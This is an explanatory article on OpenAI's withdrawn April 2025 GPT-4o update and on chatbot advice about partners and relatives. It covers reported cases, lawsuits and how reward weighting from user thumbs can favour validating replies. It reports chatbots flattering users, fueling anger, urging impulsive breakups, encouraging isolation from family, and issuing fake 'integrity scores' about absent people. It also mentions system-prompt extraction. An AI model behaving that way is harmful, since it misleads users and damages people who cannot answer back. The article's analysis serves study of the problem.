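# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and chatbot advice about other people

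## What did OpenAI release and withdraw in April 2025?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Over the weekend, people complained that the new version praised users excessively, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on Monday 28 April.

A week after the release, OpenAI said the new version had encouraged users' anger and doubts as well as praising them. It also admitted that people had come to use ChatGPT for advice on deeply personal matters. Such matters tend to involve other people. When a user asks whether to leave a husband or how to answer a sister's message, the model has little to go on beyond the user's description of that person. The person described is not in the conversation, so they cannot correct the description or rate the answer.

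### GPT-4o and its versions

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single neural network handles text, images and sound (*Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024). Free users could use it, and paying subscribers could send up to five times as many messages. It stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT entirely on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

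OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for a succession of different models. It made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch, according to its long postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release notes show six dated updates between August 2024 and April 2025, and OpenAI does not specify which five it means. Users sometimes learned little about what had changed. In August 2024, OpenAI told them that people tended to prefer the latest version, but that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed.

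The two GPT-4o versions relevant here came out on 27 March 2025 and at the end of April, and OpenAI withdrew the second. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI staff called the March version GG and the withdrawn update HH.

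Successive versions differ mostly in their post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant. According to OpenAI, the model first learns from example answers written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal. Signals may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it, and the weight OpenAI gives each one shapes the finished model's character.

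Before a general release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test. It gives the candidate version to a small number of users and compares it with the current version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and how people use the product.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's first message. OpenAI can rewrite it in an evening without retraining the model.

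### Sycophancy, and the rule against it

In ordinary English, a sycophant is someone who flatters others to get something. Researchers use the word for a fault in language models, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Later definitions have often focused on truthfulness. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a paper on how to measure the trait, describes one popular definition as the tendency to produce answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones.

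That definition works well for questions with checkable answers, but less well for a question such as whether to forgive a friend, where there may be no fact to get wrong and any failure would be one of judgment. A broader definition of sycophancy covers both cases: a model's tendency to give answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy two weeks before the release. The 11 April edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, contained a section headed "Don't be sycophantic." OpenAI wrote that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all ..." Under this rule, the model should give the same facts however the user phrases a question. On matters of opinion, it should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise.

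The same document forbids white lies. In OpenAI's example, a user confesses to having cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply that she surely will if the user is truly sorry, because that is a lie to ease the user's anxiety. In the approved reply, the assistant offers sympathy, declines to predict how she will respond, and discusses ways to rebuild trust. So OpenAI had considered at least one conversation about an absent person, and had concluded that the assistant should admit it doesn't know what she will do.

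### From release to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the since-withdrawn update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, which is why most accounts give only the later date. In its release notes that Friday, OpenAI listed better timing in saving memories (details about a user that ChatGPT keeps for later conversations), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model "more proactive". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported.

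In its postmortem, OpenAI faulted itself for not announcing the update proactively, which it had not done because it expected the change to be subtle. This admission is slightly odd given Altman's post, but users had no warning in the notes that the model would agree with them more. Altman conceded early on that the model "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise, and promised a fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) included that remark in its original report of Saturday 26 April.

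Over the weekend, users posted many examples on social media. One told GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it answered, "That's incredibly powerful." *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reproduced that exchange, along with a joke by the blogger Tim Urban that he felt like Mark Twain after pasting in some chapters of his manuscript. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that another user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and GPT-4o said the idea had potential.

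Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, described a Reddit user who said they had told ChatGPT about their decision to stop taking medication and received the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Gerken also mentions a screenshot in which ChatGPT praised a user for being angry at someone who had asked for directions. This case is minor and perhaps invented, but it involves another person. ChatGPT took the user's side against a stranger who had apparently done nothing wrong.

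The screenshots make it likely that the withdrawn update could produce such answers, but it is hard to tell how often it did. People share exchanges that are absurd or alarming, some of these users were plainly baiting the model, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. Ordinary work seems to have prompted flattery too. When Goldman asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "a game-changer" and complimented her on her "great instincts" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

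After monitoring usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. It published neither version, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both, and the developer Simon Willison compared them. The earlier prompt, as Willison (2025) quotes it, included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement included "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

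OpenAI later confirmed that the deleted line, which some people blamed in the first days, had not caused the sycophancy, according to an update Willison added to his post. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while the company replaced the model, since changing a model's instructions does not undo its training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the habit is part of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can simply switch it off.

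OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours to complete it, because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). After the rollback, ChatGPT was running on the March version again.

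Nobody can have used the withdrawn update in ChatGPT for much more than five days, so any conversation that went on for weeks was mostly with another version. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which includes the March version. *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) had reported similar complaints about that version on 22 April.

### Two accounts of the same behaviour

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In this short post, the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", and attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback. It added that sycophantic conversations "can be uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress."

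Much of OpenAI's 29 April post treats the problem as one of manner. OpenAI reasoned that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, so it promised users more control and a choice of several personalities. It also promised to change its training to steer the model away from sycophancy and to build in more honesty. Willison called the post "relatively thin", and a reader could finish it thinking that the update's main harm was making some people uncomfortable with compliments.

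A day before OpenAI said more, he had described the worry differently, telling Goldman that people might "make meaningful life decisions based on advice" whose real purpose was to make them feel good.

The postmortem of 2 May is much fuller. Willison compared it to the reports that engineers write after an outage. OpenAI explained how it trains and tests its models, gave a day-by-day timeline, and acknowledged that it had launched the update even though some of its own testers felt that the model was slightly off. It also described the behaviour more broadly than before, writing that the update aimed to please the user "not just as flattery" but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

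Validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions are different acts from flattery. Flattery is about the user, such as telling them that their manuscript is brilliant or their café has potential. Anger is usually at someone else, and a model that fuels it has to accept, or at least play along with, a view of what that person did. Doubts can be about anything, such as a job or a medicine, but validating a user's doubts about a partner's honesty passes a kind of judgment on the partner. Urging impulsive actions goes beyond agreeing with what the user is already inclined to do, because the model supplies some of the push. The words "agreeable" and "supportive" in the 29 April post could at a stretch cover validating doubts and fueling anger, but nothing in the post covers urging impulsive actions.

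On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that the behaviour could cause discomfort and distress. In its later postmortem, it wrote that the behaviour went "beyond just being uncomfortable or unsettling" and raised safety concerns, including mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

The sentence about fueling anger is some evidence, because it is a company's admission against its own interest. But OpenAI published no transcripts or figures with it, so the postmortem doesn't show how often the model fueled anger or whom the users were angry at. The harms it lists are all harms to the user, and neither post mentions the people whom users were talking about.

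OpenAI came closest to discussing advice about other people in the last paragraph of its postmortem. The company wrote that one of its biggest lessons was to recognise fully that people had started to use ChatGPT "for deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. It admitted that "at the time, this wasn't a primary focus". OpenAI said such advice would now be a more meaningful part of its safety work because so many people were depending on a single system for guidance.

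The admission is slightly at odds with the *Model Spec*, which had included the question about the unfaithful partner for at least three weeks. Presumably both are accurate, and OpenAI had published guidance on how a model should answer one such question but had not yet made personal advice a priority in deciding whether a model was fit to release. OpenAI did not estimate how many people were asking for personal advice.

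## What have chatbots been reported to say about users' partners and families?

An invented example shows how a chatbot could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. A woman tells the chatbot that her partner forgot their anniversary, that she waited at home for him all evening, and that she wonders whether to leave him. She says nothing else about him.

If a user doubts her partner because he forgot something, a chatbot might validate her doubt by saying, "It makes sense that you're questioning this. People remember what matters to them." This sounds gentle, but it implies that he forgot because he doesn't care enough, when he may have forgotten because he had worked nights all week.

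A reply that fuels her anger might be: "He left you sitting there and didn't even have the decency to apologise. That's contempt." She never mentioned whether he apologised, but the chatbot assumed he hadn't, an assumption that suits her mood.

A chatbot urging an impulsive act might write, "You already know the answer. Pack a bag tonight, before he can talk you out of it." This in effect advises the user not to listen to the other person's explanation.

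A reply that helps her think might be: "That sounds like a lonely evening, and I'm sorry. I can't tell from here why he forgot. Has he said anything about it? Were you already thinking of leaving before last night?" This acknowledges her hurt without judging him. OpenAI came to describe the right answer similarly. *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a September 2025 Futurism investigation by Harrison Dupré, quotes an August 2025 OpenAI blog post saying that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, and that it should ask questions and weigh pros and cons instead.

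Holding back is not always right, though. If the woman had written that her partner hits her, a good reply would accept her account and help her get to safety, even though the chatbot would have only her side. Siding with the user is a fault only when the model's judgment of the absent person goes well beyond what the user has said.

Real cases are harder to assess than this one, because outsiders rarely see the whole conversation.

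### Accounts from the days of the update

Few of the examples from late April 2025 concern other people, and there is little evidence for them. VentureBeat (2025) reported two on 28 April, the day the rollback began.

A Reddit user wrote that a friend who was having trouble in a relationship had asked ChatGPT for help. The user thought ChatGPT had been "actually pretty good at that" in the past, but wrote that it was now telling the friend that "whatever negative thoughts they have is correct and they should break up." Clement Delangue, the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, shared a screenshot of the post and warned about manipulation.

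This account is second-hand. The post includes neither the friend's own account nor the questions and answers from the chats. The poster was also arguing, in the post's title, that people should run AI models on their own computers because OpenAI was manipulating its users. Unlike most of the later accounts, this one usefully compares the new version with the old one on the same kind of question, but the comparison is one person's impression of someone else's chats.

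AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI companies, posted a test prompt in which the user claims to have stopped taking medication and left their family "because I know they made the radio signals come through the walls". GPT-4o thanked the user for their trust and praised them for "standing up for yourself and taking control of your own life". It added that the user was listening to what they knew deep down, even when others didn't understand.

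Nobody had left a family, and AISafetyMemes presumably wrote the prompt to get an alarming answer. Still, the prompt describes fairly obvious symptoms of psychosis, and the reply contains no question about them. The reply doesn't state that the relatives sent any signals, but it praises the user for leaving them and treats other people's disbelief as a failure of understanding. If the account ran the test on the day it posted the result, OpenAI had already put in the new system prompt telling the model to avoid sycophantic flattery.

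### Breakups and family quarrels in spring 2025

In May, NDTV's *Are AI Chatbots Fueling Breakups?* relayed two press stories about breakups. In the first, which came from Vice, a man complained that his girlfriend used ChatGPT for therapy and relationship advice and "brings up things ChatGPT told her in arguments later on." He didn't say what those things were, or whether they were wrong. He seems to have been bothered that she came to their arguments with a second opinion about him, formed without his input.

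The other story came from a Reddit forum for people with relationship OCD, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder involving persistent, intrusive doubts about one's partner or one's own feelings. A user wrote that ChatGPT had made them break up with their partner and that they now felt stupid and panicked. An OCD treatment service's account replied that engineers work hard to make the program sound authoritative, and that this comes with many caveats.

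If the post is accurate, it illustrates why validating doubts can do harm. Someone with relationship OCD may repeatedly seek reassurance about the same doubt. A friend who knew about the condition would probably recognise this pattern, but a chatbot that treats each doubt as an insight would make it worse. But neither the user's messages nor the partner's view is public.

According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a DeepLearning.AI article, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, before the update, that her son had had a "delusional breakdown" and that ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. The FTC received seven complaints in which people blamed chatbots for causing or worsening delusions and paranoia.

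### The marriages in Futurism's investigation

Harrison Dupré's investigation, the largest collection of such stories about couples, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key role in the end of a marriage or long relationship. Nearly all were going through a divorce, often with a custody battle. Futurism also reviewed chat logs, messages between spouses, court records and other documents, and kept everyone anonymous.

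One husband had been with his wife for nearly 15 years. They almost split up in 2023 but reconciled, and he thought the next two years were very good. In the summer of 2025, old arguments came back, and he found that she had been talking to ChatGPT at length about him and their marriage. "It's only giving her back what she's putting in," he said. The marriage fell apart in about four weeks. During one fight, their ten-year-old son texted his parents to ask them not to divorce, and the husband said his wife asked ChatGPT to write the reply.

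Futurism obtained a recording of another married couple, two women in a moving car with their small children in the back. The driver asks ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about her wife and requests an analysis as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. ChatGPT answers that most marriage therapists would probably consider the wife's responses "unfair and emotionally harmful", and it describes her request not to fight in front of the children as "avoidance through boundaries". The wife is in the passenger seat and sometimes tries to interrupt, but ChatGPT is answering the driver.

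This recording is better evidence than an ex-spouse's memory because it preserves both the prompts and the replies. It also shows how much the driver pushed for agreement. ChatGPT agreed and added a claim about what therapists in general would think.

Several other people described partners who used ChatGPT's text against them in arguments. One woman's husband sent her "pages and pages" of it, mostly to disprove things she had said. She eventually told him she wanted to hear his views in his own words. Another woman said her ex-husband cited ChatGPT in couples counselling when the counsellor pushed back, and then refused to go again. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Futurism that a good therapist helps people see their blind spots and the other person's perspective, and that validation alone can't do this.

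A man said his wife had managed her bipolar disorder well for years until she began using ChatGPT heavily, stopped sleeping and stopped taking her medication. She followed him around the house reading aloud what ChatGPT had written about him and their marriage. One evening she shoved him into a door, and police arrested her for domestic violence. Court records confirm details of the arrest but don't establish that ChatGPT made her ill. Her heavy use could have been a symptom of a manic episode that had already begun.

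Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told the Financial Times that a girlfriend had broken up with him by having ChatGPT explain "how awful my behavior was". He said he didn't think he had been a rat, so it didn't make him feel too bad. ChatGPT seems to have written what she asked for, and there is no sign that it gave her the idea of leaving.

OpenAI told Futurism that people sometimes turn to ChatGPT in sensitive moments, and that the company was working with experts to have the chatbot answer carefully. OpenAI didn't discuss the individual marriages.

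### Lawsuits over contact with family

On 6 November 2025, two organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in California state courts. The suits concern users who died by suicide or suffered delusions, and the plaintiffs are surviving users or users' families. In its announcement, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Two of the suits contain detailed allegations of what ChatGPT said about the user's family.

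The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide in July 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep away from them. He had stopped answering their calls because he was anxious about finding a job. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Encouraged a Suicidal Man to Isolate From Friends and Family* that when Shamblin said he felt guilty about not calling his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT allegedly replied, "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a calendar said 'birthday'", and told him that feeling "real" mattered more than "any forced text".

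The month before his death, his parents asked the police to check on him after noticing that he hadn't left his flat for days. ChatGPT allegedly called this "violating". When he asked how to answer his parents' worried messages, it wrote, "You don't owe them immediacy," and praised him for keeping his phone on silent. According to Deseret News, CNN reviewed about 70 pages of messages from his last hours and thousands more from the months before, so at least part of this record has been checked independently.

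Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old from North Carolina, is suing over her conversations with ChatGPT. She had used it for writing and translation before asking it about spirituality. According to her lawyers, ChatGPT wrote that her parents had "played roles in a story too small for your soul" and that her first parents had been celestial beings. Worried relatives and friends then asked the police to visit her. ChatGPT told her that she didn't have to let the officers in and was "under no obligation to explain". She says she ended up estranged from her family and facing bankruptcy.

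Some of these sentences are true, since an adult usually doesn't have to answer a text at once and in many situations may refuse to open the door to the police. But if the allegations are accurate, relatives in both cases had noticed that something was badly wrong, and ChatGPT treated their concern as an intrusion.

OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. The Tech Justice Law Project, which filed the suits with the Social Media Victims Law Center, has published the complaints. At least one of the other suits, brought by an Oregon man's widow, is now in a coordinated California proceeding, according to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

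### When the person complained about goes to court

In most of the accounts above, the absent person lost a relationship. Plaintiffs in several later lawsuits claim that ChatGPT's judgment of someone led to harassment, violence or expensive litigation.

The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a quarrel between a woman and her lawyer. She had settled a disability claim against Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she was unhappy with the settlement, and her lawyer wrote to her that it was final. According to the complaint, as quoted by FindLaw, she gave his letter to ChatGPT and asked "whether she was being gaslighted". ChatGPT allegedly concluded that the lawyer's tactics "constituted gaslighting" and were meant to manipulate her emotionally.

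She fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself with ChatGPT's help. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* counts 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. The insurer wants $10.3 million from OpenAI, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. OpenAI responded that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

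This case is unusual because the absent person's position can be partly checked. The lawyer had said that the settlement was final, and her attempt to reopen the case failed. ChatGPT also had his letter, not just her description of him. It allegedly still answered a question about her feelings when she needed to know whether he was right about the law.

*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint that the law firm Edelson PC filed on 9 April 2026, contains the most detailed allegations about an absent person. Doe is a San Francisco woman whose ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, asked ChatGPT to interpret their breakup and assign blame for it. Her lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him "what he wanted to hear", namely that she was manipulative and that he was a rational man who had done nothing wrong. Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*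 quotes that phrase from the court papers.

ChatGPT allegedly produced dozens of reports on Doe in the style of psychological assessments. One gave the ex-boyfriend a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and Doe 26%. Another rated her on twelve dimensions, including truthfulness. A report described her efforts to get him mental health help as "weaponized concern". Some reports included a made-up citation style that alluded to the American Psychological Association and a claim that the analysis was of a kind worth $3,000 an hour.

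These scores were not real measurements, because ChatGPT had only his account of her and could not test it. But a score can look objective to someone who receives it in an email, and Doe says he sent one such report to her family, friends, business associates and managers. In her complaint to OpenAI, she said her score in that report was 31.2 out of 120, which is also 26%.

In July 2025, Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a professional. He answered that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He said it used to tell him that he was "metabolically broken", but its assessment had changed after "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". He took this as proof that he had been right, though he may have just kept arguing until the answers suited him.

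OpenAI's automated systems flagged his account that August for content about mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI deactivated the account, then restored it the next day after a review. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. An OpenAI support worker called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. According to the complaint, he later threatened her life. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

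Edelson's lawyers admit in a footnote that Doe had no direct access to his chat logs. They relied on the reports and letters he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails to OpenAI that he had copied her into. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of the logs and keep the account suspended until at least 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. This seems inconsistent with the support worker's reply in November.

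Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Doe also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Such a ban would protect the person being described, whatever the user wanted. Her lawyers say OpenAI's usage policies already prohibited evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal traits, and that OpenAI failed to enforce this rule.

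Two further suits concern violence within a family. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut house they shared, and then himself. Her estate sued that December. According to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*, the estate alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother was watching him and confirmed his belief that she and a friend had tried to poison him. Fortune (2025) names the model as GPT-4o.

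Some of the chats are public because Soelberg had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through them. The public chats contain no conversation about killing his mother. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and did not address the substance of the allegations.

James Gates, from Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI on 5 November 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's mistrust of him while the couple discussed divorce, and then helped her plan to poison him. His lawyers call ChatGPT "an echo chamber and amplifier" for her fears that he was spying on her and planning to leave her and her children with nothing (Hindustan Times, *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband, lawsuit against OpenAI in California alleges*). The chatbot allegedly referred to his "narcissistic, manipulative personality" (Attack of the Fanboy,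 *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him*) and praised her as "sharp" and "brilliant" (Tom's Guide, *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*).

Gates says he has read his wife's chat logs, and CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* quotes his conclusion that "She didn't act alone." But prosecutors dropped the attempted murder charge against her in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Attack of the Fanboy could not independently verify her side. OpenAI said it had banned her account and given information to the police.

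The husband couldn't answer what his wife said about him in the chats. In the lawsuit he describes her, but she isn't a party to the case, and the public has heard almost nothing from her.

### How much the cases can prove

The table lists the cases roughly in order of when the conversations took place or the story appeared. "Version" means the version of ChatGPT the user was most likely talking to.

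| Case | Date | Likely version | Who is speaking | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son told to ignore his parents | Complaint of March 2025 | Earlier than the withdrawn update | The user's mother | Complaint to the FTC |
| Lawyer accused of gaslighting (Nippon Life) | About early 2025; suit March 2026 | Unknown | The insurer | Complaint and the user's court filings |
| Friend told to break up | Late April 2025 | Withdrawn update | A Reddit user, about a friend | Reddit post only |
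| "Radio signals" test | 28 April 2025 | Withdrawn update, probably | A critical account | Prompt and reply |
| Girlfriend quoting ChatGPT | May 2025 | Unknown | The boyfriend | His remarks only |
| Relationship-OCD breakup | May 2025 | Unknown | The user | Reddit post only |
| Madden | Suit November 2025 | GPT-4o, version unknown | The user | Complaint quoting chats |
| Shamblin | Mid-2025; suit November 2025 | GPT-4o after the rollback | The user's parents | Complaint; messages reviewed by CNN |
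| Adams | Before August 2025; suit December 2025 | GPT-4o, version unknown | The mother's estate | The user's videos; no full logs |
| Futurism's marriages | Mostly 2025 | Not stated | Mostly the spouses complained about | Chat logs, a recording, court records |
| Hinton | Reported in 2025 | Unknown | The ex-boyfriend | His remarks only |
| Doe | From about April 2025; suit April 2026 | GPT-4o, probably several versions | The ex-girlfriend | Reports and emails; no logs at filing |
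| Gates | About April to September 2025; suit November 2026 | GPT-4o, mostly after the rollback | The husband | Chat logs; screenshots in the complaint |

Even when ChatGPT's exact words survive, some of the context is usually missing. Its answers depend on the earlier conversation, the user's standing instructions, and its saved memory, and a screenshot shows only part of this. People can also ask the same question several times and post the worst answer. In the Doe case, her lawyers treat the label "Strict Mode" on one report as an attempt to look rigorous, but the ex-boyfriend may have asked for it. Whether he did matters for deciding what went wrong, because writing a hostile report on request is a different failure from volunteering one, though both can hurt the person described.

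Most of the spouses Harrison Dupré quotes are people whose partners complained about them to ChatGPT, and many are fighting those partners over custody. A parent in that position has good reason to blame the chatbot, and lawyers pick the most damaging lines from long records. This doesn't make the accounts false, and they give the side the chatbot didn't hear. But a reader who has only these accounts is also hearing just one side.

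Harrison Dupré concedes that some of the partnerships may really have been bad and that the AI may have given "solid advice". Several people told Futurism that their spouses had suddenly accused them of abuse after long sessions with ChatGPT, and they deny the accusations. Some of those denials may be true, but a few of the spouses may have put up with bad treatment for years before ChatGPT became the first to tell them so. Counting breakups therefore can't measure the harm, because a breakup is sometimes a good outcome.

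It is even harder to say what would have happened without the chatbot. The couple who separated after four weeks had nearly done so two years earlier. People tend to ask for relationship advice when a relationship is already in trouble, and ChatGPT had around 800 million active users by late 2025. Many of them will therefore leave a partner shortly after asking ChatGPT about the relationship, even if its answers make no difference. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to give similar people different replies and compare what they do next.

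The cases don't show how common the problem is either. Meetali Jain, the lawyer who runs Tech Justice Law, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 over harms they blame on chatbots, including withdrawal from relationships, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Social media on steroids'* (2026). These people sought out a lawyer known for suing AI companies, so their cases reveal little about ordinary users. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says serious cases involving delusions are rare and more likely in people who already have mental health problems. He was not talking about ordinary quarrels between couples, which people are unlikely to report to a psychiatrist or a regulator.

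OpenAI and other AI companies have generally fought such lawsuits by arguing that what a chatbot writes is protected speech, that product liability law doesn't cover it, and that the companies are not directly responsible for users' crimes, the Hindustan Times reports. If the courts accept the free speech argument, they may never need to decide whether ChatGPT's replies changed what anyone did.

The cases are better evidence of what ChatGPT can write. The recording from the car, the messages that CNN reviewed and the reports on Doe come from different people with different problems, and in each ChatGPT judged someone based on one side's account. Fabrication or selective quotation is unlikely to explain all of them.

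These accounts are weak evidence about the withdrawn update. Only the Reddit post and the "radio signals" test clearly date from the few days it was in use. Doe told OpenAI in November 2025 that the harassment had lasted seven months, and Gates's lawyers date his wife's chats from around April. Both cases may therefore include conversations with the update, but they continued for months after it was withdrawn. The mother's complaint to the FTC predates the update. If these accounts are even roughly accurate, other versions of ChatGPT also sided with users against people who weren't there, so OpenAI's changes that April can't be the only cause.

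## How did the training make the model take the user's side?

OpenAI has described its training in enough detail to work through an example. Suppose the model could give either of two replies to the woman whose partner forgot their anniversary. In the balanced reply, it sympathises, says it can't tell why he forgot, and asks whether he has said anything about it. In the validating reply, it tells her that people remember what matters to them and that she is right to question the relationship.

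### How an answer gets its score

In the first stage of post-training, which OpenAI calls supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. Someone writing an ideal answer to a relationship question can consider the partner's side because, unlike the user, the writer has no personal grievance against the partner.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training favours the ones that score higher. The model might write a balanced answer on one attempt and a validating one on another. The scores for this woman's conversation have to rest on somebody's judgment, because a program can't check whether she should doubt her partner as it could check the answer to a maths problem.

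Users can't judge these practice answers, because they never see them. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, on people's past judgments to predict how people would judge a new answer. OpenAI's two posts don't explain how it turned thumbs into scores. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict the thumbs. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that this would be unusual. A textbook reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, whereas a thumb rates a single answer. If the woman clicks thumbs-up on a validating reply, OpenAI learns that she liked it, but not whether she would have liked a balanced reply more.

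Meta has published a method for this kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations with the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would mark an answer with a heart. Users heart only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers added hearted examples until these made up a tenth of the data. The finished reward model predicted hearts well but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to refusals.

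### What changed in April

OpenAI often tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI said in its postmortem that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI most fully described one change, an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It partly defended this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

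An example with numbers shows how this could happen. OpenAI published neither its weights nor its scores, so these numbers are invented. Let w be the weight on user feedback, so that

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user-feedback score.

Suppose the balanced reply gets a primary score of 0.8 and a user-feedback score of 0.4. The validating reply gets 0.5 on the primary score, because it judges the partner on almost no evidence, but 0.9 on user feedback. If user feedback has weight w and the primary score has weight 1 − w, the balanced reply's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the validating reply's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The totals are equal when w is 0.375, so training favours the balanced reply below that weight and the validating reply above it.

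How much the model's behaviour then changes depends on how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealised formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × total reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A larger β favours high-scoring answers more strongly. The last column of the table applies this formula with β = 50, assuming that the model was equally likely to give either reply before training.

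| Weight on user feedback (w) | Balanced reply's total | Validating reply's total | Chance of the validating reply after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 99% |

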